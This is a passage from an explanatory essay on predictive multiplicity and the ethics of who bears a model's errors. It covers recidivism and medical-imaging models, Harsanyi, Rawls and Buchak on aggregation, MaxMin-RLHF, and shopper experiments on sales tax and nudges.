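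Models can disagree less in practice. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 possible replacements for RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. On average, any two of these models agreed about 91 percent of prisoners, and all 78 agreed about roughly 70 percent. They agreed this often because they largely made the same mistakes. Agreement is therefore not evidence that a prediction is right, and a person whom every model misjudges has no conflicting prediction to cite.

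Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found both problems in medical images. They trained 50 copies of each model, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. Almost all copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but they did not all agree on 1.2 percent of images for one model of blood cells and 50 percent for one of breast ultrasounds, the lowest and highest shares. Some images were misclassified by every copy, and comparing copies could not reveal those errors. Copies of larger models disagreed less when they were also more accurate. This fits a bound from Marx and colleagues, since two models that are each wrong about 10 percent of people can disagree about at most 20 percent.

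All these figures depend on how thoroughly the researchers search for rival models. In a synthetic test in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) missed much of the disagreement between models when they retrained on the same data with different settings, but found most of it when they retrained on resampled data. Lockfisch and colleagues varied only the starting weights, so they may have understated the disagreement.

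### Must the errors fall on someone?

One can reply that an imperfect model has to be wrong about somebody. A different model that was right about Kasey would have been wrong about someone else, so Kasey's complaint does not show that the choice of model was a bad one. This reply is right when the remaining errors are unavoidable, because any way of choosing between equally accurate models then leaves about the same number of people misjudged.

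But disagreement between models is often a sign that some errors are avoidable. In the example with 100 cases, at most one of the four models is wrong about any case, so a majority vote gets all 100 right. Voting helps much less when models share their mistakes, as the Catalan models did.

Roth and colleagues offer a more general method. If two models disagree substantially about many people, there must be a large group for which one predicts a clearly higher average than the other. Comparing both predictions with the group's actual average shows that at least one model is wrong. Correcting that model makes it more accurate, and repeating the process soon produces two models that agree about almost everyone. The corrected models may be of a different type from the originals, so the method is not bound by restrictions such as linearity.

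The method makes the models agree, but their shared predictions can still be wrong. Models A and B disagree about the 50 cases with the first feature because A predicts that all are positive and B predicts that none are. Half are positive, so the method moves both models' predictions to 50 percent for that group. The models now agree completely, but their prediction for each of the 50 cases is still off by 50 percentage points, too high or too low.

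Comparably accurate models will still disagree about some people. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose giving each person a conflict ratio, the share of these models that make the minority prediction. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. They argue that the European Union's AI Act supports this, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons". They acknowledge that the Act does not explain how to choose those persons, and that their proposal goes beyond what it currently requires of organizations that use such systems.

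An operator who knows which predictions are in dispute can abstain from them and refer the cases to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this made the remaining predictions more accurate. But *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that if a system abstains whenever rival models conflict, its abstention rate equals the share of people who receive conflicting predictions, which would be 44 percent in the COMPAS data. Roth and colleagues suggest making such cases rare first, so that an institution can afford a panel of experts for the few that remain.

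They also suggest giving people like Kasey the benefit of the doubt. Singh and Castillo tested this by assigning each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of their 78 models. On people released in 2019, this policy achieved a better balance of errors than voting or picking a model at random. It wrongly flagged 28 percent of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43 percent for a standard model of the same type. But it missed 31 percent of those who did reoffend, compared with 17 percent for the standard model, so it moves some of the harm from prisoners to the victims of later crimes. The policy also can't work when only one kidney or one job is available.

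Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose allocating scarce goods by a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better chances, in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They object to fixed rankings partly because these treat uncertain estimates as certain and can reject the same people repeatedly. Whether a lottery is fair is an ethical question, but its effect on the distribution of errors can be calculated. Suppose 100 people face four decisions each, with the features and outcomes in the table above. With one fixed model, 25 people are misjudged all four times and 75 never are. If the operator picks one of the four models at random for each person and each decision, the expected number of mistakes is still 100, but the chance that a given person is misjudged every time falls to 0.4 percent. However, about 68 people are now misjudged at least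 once, instead of 25. Randomizing therefore helps when repeated errors do the most harm, but it hurts more people when a single error does lasting damage.

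## Ethics and risk: does it matter who bears the errors?

A lottery between models spreads the same number of mistakes over more people. Whether that is better depends on whether the distribution of losses matters or only their total. For example, two policies for the same 100 people could both produce a total loss of 100. Under the even policy, everyone loses 1. Under the concentrated policy, 5 people lose 20 each and the rest lose nothing.

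These losses are measured in units of well-being, which already account for any harm that doesn't grow in proportion to the size of an error. Losing 20 is therefore exactly 20 times as bad for someone as losing 1, and anyone who still prefers the even policy must give some weight to how the losses are spread across people.

### The case for looking only at the total

According to the harmlessness argument, only the total of the errors matters. It is more plausible that only the total of the losses matters. Harsanyi, whose theorem Wojtowicz and colleagues used to justify adding up values, gave two arguments for this view in papers published in 1953 and 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018) write in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that he built a theory of social welfare on a newly developed theory of individual decisions, expected utility theory. In this theory, the value of a gamble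 is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes that both individual and moral evaluations follow expected utility theory. It also assumes Ex-Ante Pareto: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a simple proof in which two people divide fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least.

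1. In a joint toss, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they would like or both get coconuts. In an either-or toss, the coin decides which of them gets the good fruit and which gets a coconut.
2. Each person has an even chance of the good fruit in either toss, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good.
3. Let two coconuts have a value of zero. The joint toss is then worth half the value of both people getting good fruit. The either-or toss is worth half the value of only Ann getting it plus half the value of only Bob getting it.
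4. The value of both getting good fruit therefore equals the value of only Ann getting it plus the value of only Bob getting it.
5. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, Ex-Ante Pareto makes the overall value depend on Ann's utility alone, and the same holds for Bob if Ann gets the coconut.

Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of people's utilities. If it also doesn't matter who has which level of well-being, everyone's utility counts equally. Step 2 implies that a model with an even chance of being right about everybody or wrong about everybody is as good as one that is sure to be wrong about half the people, as long as each person has the same chance of being modeled wrongly under both.

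Harsanyi's other argument imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any of the 100 people. The observer expects to lose 1 under the even policy and 5% × 20 = 1 under the concentrated policy, so has no reason to prefer either. This calculation assumes the observer is neutral about risks to well-being, which expected utility theory does not require.

There is also a practical argument, which needs no theorem, that someone who faces many small, independent errors can reasonably ignore how each one is distributed. Suppose someone faces 1,000 decisions and has an independent 5 percent chance of losing 20 in each. Their expected total loss is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 138, so nearly everyone ends up fairly close to the 1,000 they would have lost under the even policy. But after only 10 such decisions, 60 percent of people have lost nothing and 9 percent have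 lost at least 40. And if all 1,000 decisions go against the same five people, each of them loses 20,000.

### Fair chances, before and after the draw

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem with a case in which only one of two people can receive a benefit. If giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

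A defender of Harsanyi can reply that losing a fair draw is a better outcome than never having had a chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a version of expected utility theory, by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, that accommodates Diamond's preference by letting the value of an outcome depend on what might have happened instead. But if outcomes are described this finely, the theory may rule out almost no preferences.

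Diamond's case depends on when one judges. An ex ante view compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and an ex post view compares what people end up with. Suppose five of a system's 100 users will lose 20 each. Those five could be people the operator can name in advance, or they could be chosen by lot, so that everyone faces an equal 5 percent risk. The table also includes the even policy and a shared draw, in which a single error has a 5 percent chance of affecting everybody.

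| Policy | Expected loss beforehand | Losses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five named people | 20 for five, 0 for the rest | Five people lose 20 |
| Five people drawn by lot | 1 for everyone | Five people lose 20 |
| Shared draw | 1 for everyone | Usually nobody loses; 5% of the time, everyone loses 20 |
| Even policy | 1 for everyone | Everyone loses 1 |

The expected total is 100 in every row, so someone who looks only at the total has no preference among them. Someone who wants only equal prospects objects to just the first row. Someone who looks only at results sees no difference between naming the five and drawing them by lot. That seems wrong, because the named five can complain that they had no chance of avoiding the loss. But drawing lots does not reduce the loss of 20, so it does not make the concentrated policy as good as the even one.

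Most models of human preferences involve no such draw. Someone who knew which users were unusual, as Clemente was, could predict whom a pooled model was likely to misjudge. Those users are in the same position as the five named people, even if nobody meant to single them out.

Helping every user may require deliberate randomness. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that shortlist options for people who then choose from the list, sometimes mistakenly. They prove that the algorithm that maximizes total welfare never randomizes. But in some cases, only a randomized algorithm leaves every type of user better off than they would be choosing alone.

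The two views conflict most sharply when everyone would accept a gamble. Suppose the five people drawn by lot lose 19 each instead of 20. Everyone's expected loss is then 0.95, so if people care only about expected losses, all 100 prefer the draw to a certain loss of 1. A rule that gives extra weight to those who end up worst off may still choose the even policy. The online essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that an AI that combined people's preferences by any rule other than a sum could make choices that are bad for everyone in the population.

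One answer is to reject Ex-Ante Pareto for gambles and keep it for certain outcomes, a position that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace to several philosophers and economists. All 100 people prefer the draw only because none of them knows who will lose. They know that five of them would reject it if they had that information, so their agreement may not do much to justify the draw.

### Separate persons and unpaid compensation

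The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. Weithman (2025) explains the charge in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*: utilitarians take a principle that suits the stages of one person's life and apply it to different people. Someone who loses 20 in one week and nothing in the next 19 may think the bad week worth it, because the same person also lives through the good ones. But the five people who each lose 20 get nothing from the 95 who lose nothing. Robert Nozick similarly argued that there are only individuals, some of whom lose so that others can gain, and no social being that accepts a sacrifice for its own later benefit.

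A utilitarian can answer that adding up losses does take each person seriously, because it counts everyone's loss in full. The even policy also imposes losses on some people for the sake of others, since 95 people each lose 1 so that five people can avoid most of a much larger loss.

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that we must justify each person's disappointment, the difference between what they have and what they could have had under another arrangement. The concentrated policy leaves five people 19 worse off than the even policy would, and the even policy leaves 95 people 1 worse off than the concentrated policy would, so the total disappointment is 95 either way. But Buchak holds that people who end up worse off are owed a stronger justification, which favors the even policy.

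Compensation could remove the conflict. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose a new pricing model costs five customers $20 each and saves the other 95 customers $2 each. If each of the 95 paid about $1.05, the five would lose nothing and the 95 would still be about $0.95 ahead. The model passes the Kaldor–Hicks test whether or not the 95 actually pay, but the five have a complaint only if they aren't compensated.

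An operator can compensate people for a model's errors only if it knows whom the model misjudged. A shop can refund an overcharge once it finds the mistake, but an operator cannot do the same when errors fall at random and nobody can tell which predictions are wrong.

### How much worse is the concentrated policy?

Several formulas give extra weight to large losses or to the people who bear them. A concave social welfare function adds up people's well-being after passing it through a curve that flattens at higher levels, so that a loss counts for more when it leaves someone badly off. Philosophers call the resulting view prioritarianism. One such curve is the square root. If everyone starts with a well-being of 25, the two policies score

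even: 100 × √24 = 489.9

concentrated: 95 × √25 + 5 × √5 = 486.2

The concentrated policy is worse, and by this measure it is as bad as a loss of 1.36 for each person. If everyone starts at 100, that figure falls to 1.05, because the five are still well off at 80. If the five start at 100 while everyone else starts at 25, the concentrated policy is better than the even one. So this method requires information about how well off people are, as well as their losses from the model.

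The worst-off rule, also called maximin, ranks policies by the outcome for the person who ends up with the least. If everyone starts at the same level, that person loses 1 under the even policy and 20 under the concentrated one.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst share of cases. For the worst-off 5 percent of people, it is 1 under the even policy and 20 under the concentrated policy. For the worst-off 10 percent, it is 10 under the concentrated policy, because half of those people lose 20 and half lose nothing. For all 100 percent, it is the average loss. Losses outside the chosen share don't affect the measure, so at 5 percent the concentrated policy would still score 20 if the other 95 people lost 19 each.

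Buchak's own formula is called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement over it, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, ordered from worst to best, the value is

*x*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋₁)

With *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives less weight to uncertain improvements, for example by using *r*(*p*) = *p*². *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) compares a job at a start-up, with an expected utility of 4.01, to a dull but stable job with a utility of 4. The cautious person values the start-up job at only 3.10 and takes the stable one.

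The same formula can rank distributions, with *p* standing for a share of the population. The even policy scores −1. Under the concentrated policy everyone gets at least −20, and 95 percent of people do better by 20, so it scores

−20 + 0.95² × 20 = −1.95

The worst-off 5 percent get 9.75 percent of the total weight, nearly twice their share.

Every figure in the table below is the equal loss for everyone that a rule considers just as bad as the policy.

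| Rule | Even policy | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 |
| Square root, everyone starting at 25 | 1 | 1.36 |
| Buchak's formula with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 1 | 1.95 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| Worst-off rule | 1 | 20 |

All the rules except the average rank the even policy higher, but they differ greatly in how much worse it could be and still rank higher. If everyone lost 3 instead of 1 under the even policy, only two of these rules, the square root and Buchak's formula, would rank the concentrated policy higher.

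### Risk to oneself and inequality between people

Risk aversion concerns the possible futures of one person, and inequality aversion concerns differences between the actual lives of several people. When the losses fall on the five named people, there is inequality but no risk, because everyone knows who will lose. The shared draw is risky because its outcome is uncertain, but it creates no inequality, since everyone ends up with the same loss as everyone else.

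Suppose an operator could replace the shared draw with a certain loss of 1.5 for everyone. Users with *r*(*p*) = *p*² value the draw at −1.95, so they all prefer the certain loss. A planner who dislikes inequality but is neutral about risk would keep the draw, since its expected loss is only 1 and everyone loses the same amount. If the choice is instead between a loss of 20 for each of the five named people and a loss of 1.5 for everyone, the users' attitudes to risk are irrelevant. A planner who applies Buchak's weights to the population would choose the equal loss, while one who looks only at the total would let the five bear the loss, because the total loss would be 100 instead of 150.

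Harsanyi's theorem connects the two attitudes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the theorem adds up utilities, which need not be proportional to well-being. They credit this objection to the economist Amartya Sen. The theorem supports a plain sum of well-being if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, and priority for the worse off if they should be cautious. So someone can accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still prefer the even policy, if each person ought to show the same caution on their own behalf.

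People seem to reject some trade-offs between the worst-off and the best-off person that they would accept between their own worst and best possible futures. Buchak cites work by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve that points to evidence of this difference.

Buchak's explanation begins with decisions made for a stranger. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder hurts, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Either choice would be reasonable for ourselves, but Buchak thinks we should give the acquaintance ice unless we know they would take the risk of using heat. In general, she thinks we should assume that a stranger has the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, but follow a person's own attitude when we know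 it.

Buchak then applies that cautious attitude to the distribution of benefits and losses across society. This also serves as a reply to the charge of ignoring the separateness of persons, since people may take bigger gambles with their own futures but not with other people's. On this view, an assistant could give a riskier recommendation to a user who asks for one, but its developer could not use that user's taste for risk to justify concentrating losses on somebody else.

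### Objections to Buchak's theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely discussed worry about theories like Buchak's is that they allow people to be inconsistent over time. Suppose someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² can have 1 for certain or take a gamble that begins with a coin toss. Tails pays 1.1, and heads leads to a second toss for 5 or nothing. Before the first toss, the gamble is worth 0.75² × 1.1 + 0.25² × 3.9 = 0.86, so they choose the certain 1. But after the first toss, they would prefer the gamble however the coin landed, because it pays 1.1 after tails and is worth 0.5² × 5 = 1.25 after heads.

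The same numbers create a problem for a society of two people. They can have 1 each for certain, or toss a coin that gives them 1.1 each on tails and gives one of them 5 and the other nothing on heads. With Buchak's weights, the toss leads to a better distribution however the coin lands. But behind a veil of ignorance, someone who does not know which of the two they will be faces the same gamble as before and rejects it. Nebel (2020) argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that Buchak's use of the veil leads to choices that guarantee worse distributions, and to others that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people.

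Buchak's reply to the general charge is that no argument shows that expected utility is the only rational way to value gambles. Knowing how likely each outcome is and how good it would be does not settle how much weight the worse outcomes should get. The philosopher Edward McClennen suggested that people can avoid being inconsistent over time by choosing a whole plan at the start and keeping to it.

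For a society, one could score each possible final distribution with Buchak's weights and then take the ordinary probability-weighted average of the scores. The coin toss then scores 1.175, compared with 1 for the certain option. This solves the problem of guaranteed worse distributions, but the rule is no longer derived from choice behind the veil of ignorance, and it can still reject a gamble that everyone prefers.

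Weithman objects to a different step. To calculate their chances of ending up in each social class, people behind the veil would have to know how large each class would be under every principle they consider. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this for some of the principles that might govern a whole society, but allows that the theory may suit other questions of distribution. The objection has little force against an operator who compares two versions of an assistant and has measured users' losses under each, because the operator can count the people at each level of loss.

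### Objections to the worst-off rule

The worst-off rule gives weight only to the worst-off person. Under this rule, it is better for all 100 people to lose 19 each than for five to lose 20 each, even though the total loss rises from 100 to 1,900. Applied to a person's own life, the rule resembles the attitude of someone in Buchak's paper who never drives because of the risk of an accident. Buchak calls such a person coherent but unreasonable.

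Rawls defended the rule only for how a society's main institutions distribute income, opportunities and other basic goods, once everyone's basic liberties are secure. He also thought that people behind the veil could not assign probabilities to their possible positions, so they had no averages to compare. He argued that the better off can accept having less more easily than the worse off can, because they are already more fortunate. Buchak agrees up to a point, but thinks the better off may reasonably object to losing 2,000 units so that the worse off can gain 10.

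None of these replies supports using the rule for every error an assistant makes. The rule is also sensitive to noise. When an operator has to estimate each user's loss, the estimate for the user who appears worst off is often too high, for the same reason that the top-scoring restaurant is usually overrated. An average over the worst 5 percent depends less on any one estimate.

### Training a language model for the worst-served group

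Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-off rule to groups of users. They replace the single pooled reward model with several, and train the language model as follows:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
2. Refit each reward model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Calculate the average reward that the current language model gives each group, and find the group with the lowest.
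4. Adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, and go back to step 3.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80 percent of the preference data favored positive film reviews and 20 percent favored short ones. Training on a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but long. MaxMin training produced reviews that were both positive and concise, which was possible because the two groups' preferences were compatible in this experiment.

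A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with conflicting preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted group B's choices correctly 70 percent of the time. When group A was ten times as large as group B, accuracy for group B fell to 42 percent, worse than chance. The researchers then trained versions of Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 judge how often each group would prefer the trained versions' answers to the original model's. The table gives the range of these rates across three pairs of groups.

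| Training | Wins for group A | Wins for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, ten A users per B user | 54.0–56.0% | 45.0–46.0% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 53.7–56.0% | 52.0–54.0% |
| MaxMin | 54.5–57.8% | 55.6–60.0% |

MaxMin training gave group B much better answers than the model trained on lopsided data, without appearing to make group A's worse. But it used reward models trained on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row. Compared with that row, its advantage for group B was 8, 2 and 3 points in the three pairs. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

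The experiments also made the groups easy to find. Chakraborty and colleagues built each population from two distinct types and set the method to look for two, and it sorted every simulated user correctly by the fourth round. Real users may not fall into a few clear types. The method protects the average member of each group, so a user who differs from the rest of their group can still do badly. It also doesn't account for group size, so a group of ten people can determine the training of a model that serves a million.

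A rule that favors whoever reports the largest loss also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider a wider family of rules for combining people's rewards, and design charges for giving feedback so that honest answers are the best strategy.

The hardest assumption to justify is that the levels of different groups' rewards can be compared. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would not change any predicted choice, but it could change which group counts as worst off. In the earlier population, 85 people prefer answer A by 0.5 and 15 prefer answer B by 4. Without the penalty for drifting, the worst-off rule leads the model to give answer B 11 percent of the time if each group's less preferred answer scores zero, but 89 percent of the time if each group's favorite scores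 zero. The preference data fit both scales equally well, so the developer has to decide on other grounds what it means for two groups to be equally well served.

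## Experiments with shoppers: average mistakes and varying mistakes

Economists who study shopping compare people's losses roughly, by measuring each loss as what the person would pay to avoid it and counting everyone's dollars equally. They can then express the harm from the spread of mistakes in dollars. In their experiments, the shoppers themselves make the mistakes, so a shopper's judgment takes the place of the human model, and an error is the price or value the shopper acts on minus the true one.

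### Sales tax at the register

American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the register, so shoppers can easily overlook it. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, had 2,998 people shop online for 20 household products, such as cleaning supplies. Participants twice chose the highest tag price they would pay for each product. In the first round, one group faced no tax, another their own city's sales tax, and a third triple that tax. In the second round, nobody faced a tax. About a third of the participants received a $20 budget, and a computer drew a random price for one of their decisions. If the price was below the limit they had set, they bought the product and received it by mail, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

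A shopper's attention, θ, is how much the tax lowers the highest tag price they will pay, divided by the tax. If a $1 tax lowers that price by 25 cents, θ is 0.25. A shopper who ignores the tax has a θ of 0, one who accounts for it fully has a θ of 1, and one who overreacts has a θ above 1. Average attention was 0.25 under the standard tax and 0.48 under the triple tax. Few of these mistakes came from not knowing the tax rate. Participants guessed 7.05 percent on average, against a true average of 7.32 percent, and 52 percent of them knew their rate exactly.

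A tax has an efficiency cost when it deters people from buying things they value at more than the cost of supply. The tax that buyers pay is not part of this cost, because the government receives it. If the cost of supply is constant, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A product costs *p* to supply and carries a tax *t*. A shopper who values it at *v* buys it if *v* is at least *p* + θ*t*.
2. The tax therefore deters shoppers whose values lie between *p* and *p* + θ*t*. If there are *f* shoppers for each dollar of value, that makes *f*θ*t* people.
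3. Each of them loses *v* − *p*, which ranges from 0 to θ*t* and averages θ*t*/2.
4. The total is ½*ft*²θ². If θ varies, the average of θ² replaces θ², and the cost is ½*ft*² × (E[θ]² + Var[θ]), where E[θ] is average attention and Var[θ] its variance.

This is the variance term for squared losses. For example, suppose a product costs $10 to supply and carries a $1 tax, and 800 shoppers value it at amounts spread evenly from $10 to $12, with the same spread at every level of attention. The last column of the table shows how much shoppers themselves lose by misjudging the tax, compared with full attention. Someone who overlooks the tax and pays $11 for a product worth $10.40 to them loses 60 cents.

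| Attention to the tax | Average θ | Sales lost | Efficiency cost | Shoppers' own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 | $12.50 | $112.50 |
| Half 0, half 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 | $25 | $125 |
| Three quarters 0, one quarter 1 | 0.25 | 100 | $50 | $150 |
| Everyone 1 | 1 | 400 | $200 | $0 |
| Half 0, half 2 | 1 | 400 | $400 | $200 |

Average attention and lost sales are the same in the first three rows, so a shop could not use its sales records to tell them apart, but the efficiency cost quadruples. In the last row, shoppers' errors about the tax average zero, but the shoppers still lose $200 that they would have kept if everyone had been right.

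Variation in attention raises the efficiency cost because it changes who buys. When everyone is equally attentive, the 100 people who stop buying are the ones who value the product least. When attention varies, an inattentive shopper who values it at $10.10 buys it, while an attentive one who values it at $10.90 does not.

The variance is hard to measure because it can't be inferred from total sales, and individual answers were too noisy to estimate each person's θ reliably. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones instead asked participants at the end whether they would have chosen higher tag prices without the tax. In the standard-tax group, 6 percent said yes, and their average θ was 1.10. Another 56 percent said "maybe a little" and averaged 0.44. The remaining 38 percent said no and averaged −0.17, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The differences between these averages give a lower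 bound on the variance, since they leave out any differences among people who gave the same answer. After adjusting for prices and tax rates, the bound was 0.132 for the standard tax and 0.094 for the triple tax.

For the standard tax, E[θ]² is 0.25² = 0.0625. Adding 0.132 gives about 0.19, so the estimated efficiency cost is more than 200 percent higher than it would be if everyone made the average mistake. In the $10 example, it would be about $39 instead of $12.50. The bound of 0.132 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.054 to 0.251, but even the bottom of that range would nearly double the estimated cost. For the triple tax, the increase is about 40 percent, mainly because average attention is higher.

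### Labels that work on average

Nudges are measures, such as labels and reminders, that change behavior without changing prices or removing options. Researchers often call a nudge successful if it moves average behavior in the intended direction. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which Taubinsky also worked on, shows that such a nudge can still do harm.

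In one of their examples, some people overvalue sugary drinks and ignore health labels, while others value the drinks correctly until a label scares them into undervaluing them. Suppose half the shoppers overvalue a drink by $2, and a label makes the other half undervalue it by $1. The average error falls from $1 to $0.50 and people buy fewer drinks, as the label's designers intended. But the average squared error rises from 2 to 2.5, because the label makes half the shoppers choose worse and doesn't help the other half.

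The general formula needs two quantities for each shopper. The distortion δ is the amount by which they overvalue the product, plus any cost their purchase imposes on other people. The label effect τ is the change in what they would pay, which is negative if the label puts them off. With no tax, and leaving aside sellers' profit margins and any distress the label causes, the change in welfare is approximately

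−½*s* × {ρ × [(E[δ] + E[τ])² − E[δ]²] + 2Cov[δ, τ] + Var[τ]}

Here *s* is the share of purchases lost for each dollar added to the price, and ρ is the pass-through rate, the fraction of a tax on producers that is passed on to shoppers in the price. The part in square brackets is the label's effect on the average distortion. The covariance and variance terms together give the change in the spread of distortions. If a label mainly affects the people who overvalue the product most, the covariance is negative and can outweigh the variance the label adds.

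The average effect does not matter in two cases. In the first, the government sets an optimal tax, equal to the average distortion that remains after the label. The tax can then produce any average reduction in purchases that the label would have, so the label can help only by making distortions more equal.

In the second case, supply is fixed and pass-through is zero. If a label lowers demand, the price falls until the same quantity sells, so welfare depends only on who gets the product. If every shopper overvalues the product by the same amount, the people who benefit most from it still buy it, and the error doesn't change who gets it. A label that corrects only half the shoppers would lower welfare, because some uncorrected shoppers would outbid corrected ones who would benefit more from the product. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones derive a matching result for taxes: with fixed supply, the entire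 efficiency loss comes from the variance in shoppers' attention to the tax.

### Fuel-economy and health labels

Allcott and colleagues tested labels in two online experiments. In the first, 1,267 car owners chose between hypothetical leases on a sedan that gets 23 miles per gallon and similar ones that get 30. They first stated what they would pay for each car if gas were free. The researchers subtracted the cost of gas, based on each participant's mileage and local prices, to get the "true" value of each car to that person. Participants then made choices with gas at its normal price, first without labels and later with one of four fuel-economy labels or none. They earned more if their choices matched their true values.

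In the second experiment, 2,619 people recruited through Facebook chose between 12-packs of sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth of them received a pack they had chosen. Participants saw nutrition facts, a stop-sign warning, a graphic warning or no label. The researchers estimated each person's bias from a nutrition quiz and from how strongly they agreed that they drank sugary drinks more often than they should.

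Before seeing labels, people overvalued the less efficient car by an average of $135 a year and sugary drinks by $2.56 a pack. Costs to others added another $50 a year and $1.22 a pack. The labels lowered what people would pay by an average of $59 a year for the car and $0.43 a pack for the drinks, enough to cut their market shares by about 4 and 6 percentage points. But these effects varied widely, with standard deviations of $174 and $0.86. The drink labels also had smaller effects on people with more bias. Graphic warnings had only about a third as much effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too much as on everyone else.

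The table gives the estimated change in welfare from adding labels, averaged over all the labels in each experiment.

| Case | Cars, per vehicle per year | Drinks, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | −$0.07 | +$0.11 |
| No tax, if the label affected everyone equally | +$4.36 | +$0.18 |
| Optimal tax | −$4.43 | −$0.07 |

The car labels would have produced a clear gain if they had affected everyone by the average $59, but their effects varied enough to cancel it. The drink labels still help when there is no tax, because people overvalued the drinks so much that any average reduction was worth having. With an optimal tax, both kinds of label do harm.

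The figures for drinks are more reliable than those for cars. The covariance between the car labels' effects and people's bias has a standard error of about 21,000, which translates into roughly $13 per vehicle per year. That is far larger than any figure in the cars column, so the car experiment does not show whether the labels helped or hurt. For drinks, the standard error translates into less than 1 cent.

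The type of label also seems to matter, although most of the differences between labels were not statistically significant. Graphic warnings reduced demand for sugary drinks more than nutrition facts did, but their estimated effect on welfare was worse because their effects on demand varied more from person to person and were less well targeted. People also said they would pay about $1 to avoid having graphic warnings on a pack, and about $2 to have nutrition facts on it. The table leaves out these preferences, and including them would widen the welfare gap between the two labels.

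### Why cigarette nudges look better

List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2023) reach a much more favorable result for cigarette nudges in *Judging Nudging*. They combined 53 estimates of how nudges affect quitting with 94 estimates of how smokers respond to prices. The average nudge reduced demand by about 14 percent, as much as a 28 percent price increase would. They estimate that nudging produces a welfare gain of $127 per consumer per year, compared with $97 for an optimal tax of $3.49 a pack, though the margin of error is wide.

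Their explanation depends on how much bias varies between smokers. Suppose half the smokers overvalue a pack by $2 and half undervalue it by $2. These errors average zero, and total sales are the same as if nobody made a mistake, but every smoker buys the wrong amount. No uniform tax can help, since a tax that discourages the first half also discourages the second. A nudge that corrected both errors would remove the whole loss without changing total sales, so an evaluator who looked only at sales would conclude it had done nothing.

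A nudge that corrects every smoker's mistake leaves only the harm that smoking does to others. A tax can correct the average mistake and account for that harm, but it doesn't remove the variation in mistakes between people. Such nudges therefore do better than taxes if the standard deviation of the mistakes, with more weight on people who respond more to prices, is larger than the harm to others per unit. List and colleagues put that harm at only $0.68 a pack for cigarettes. For household electricity, the harm is much larger than the spread of mistakes, and they estimate that an optimal tax would gain $1,000 per household per year, compared with $129 for nudges.

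So a wide spread of bias favors cigarette nudges, while the spread in label effects counts against the car and drink labels. The results differ mainly because List and colleagues assume that a nudge shrinks everyone's bias by the same proportion (80 percent in their leading estimates), which necessarily reduces the spread of bias. Allcott and colleagues measured the labels' effects on individuals and found that the labels increased that spread. List and colleagues call their assumption optimistic and acknowledge that their estimates overstate the gains if a nudge's effects vary independently of people's bias.

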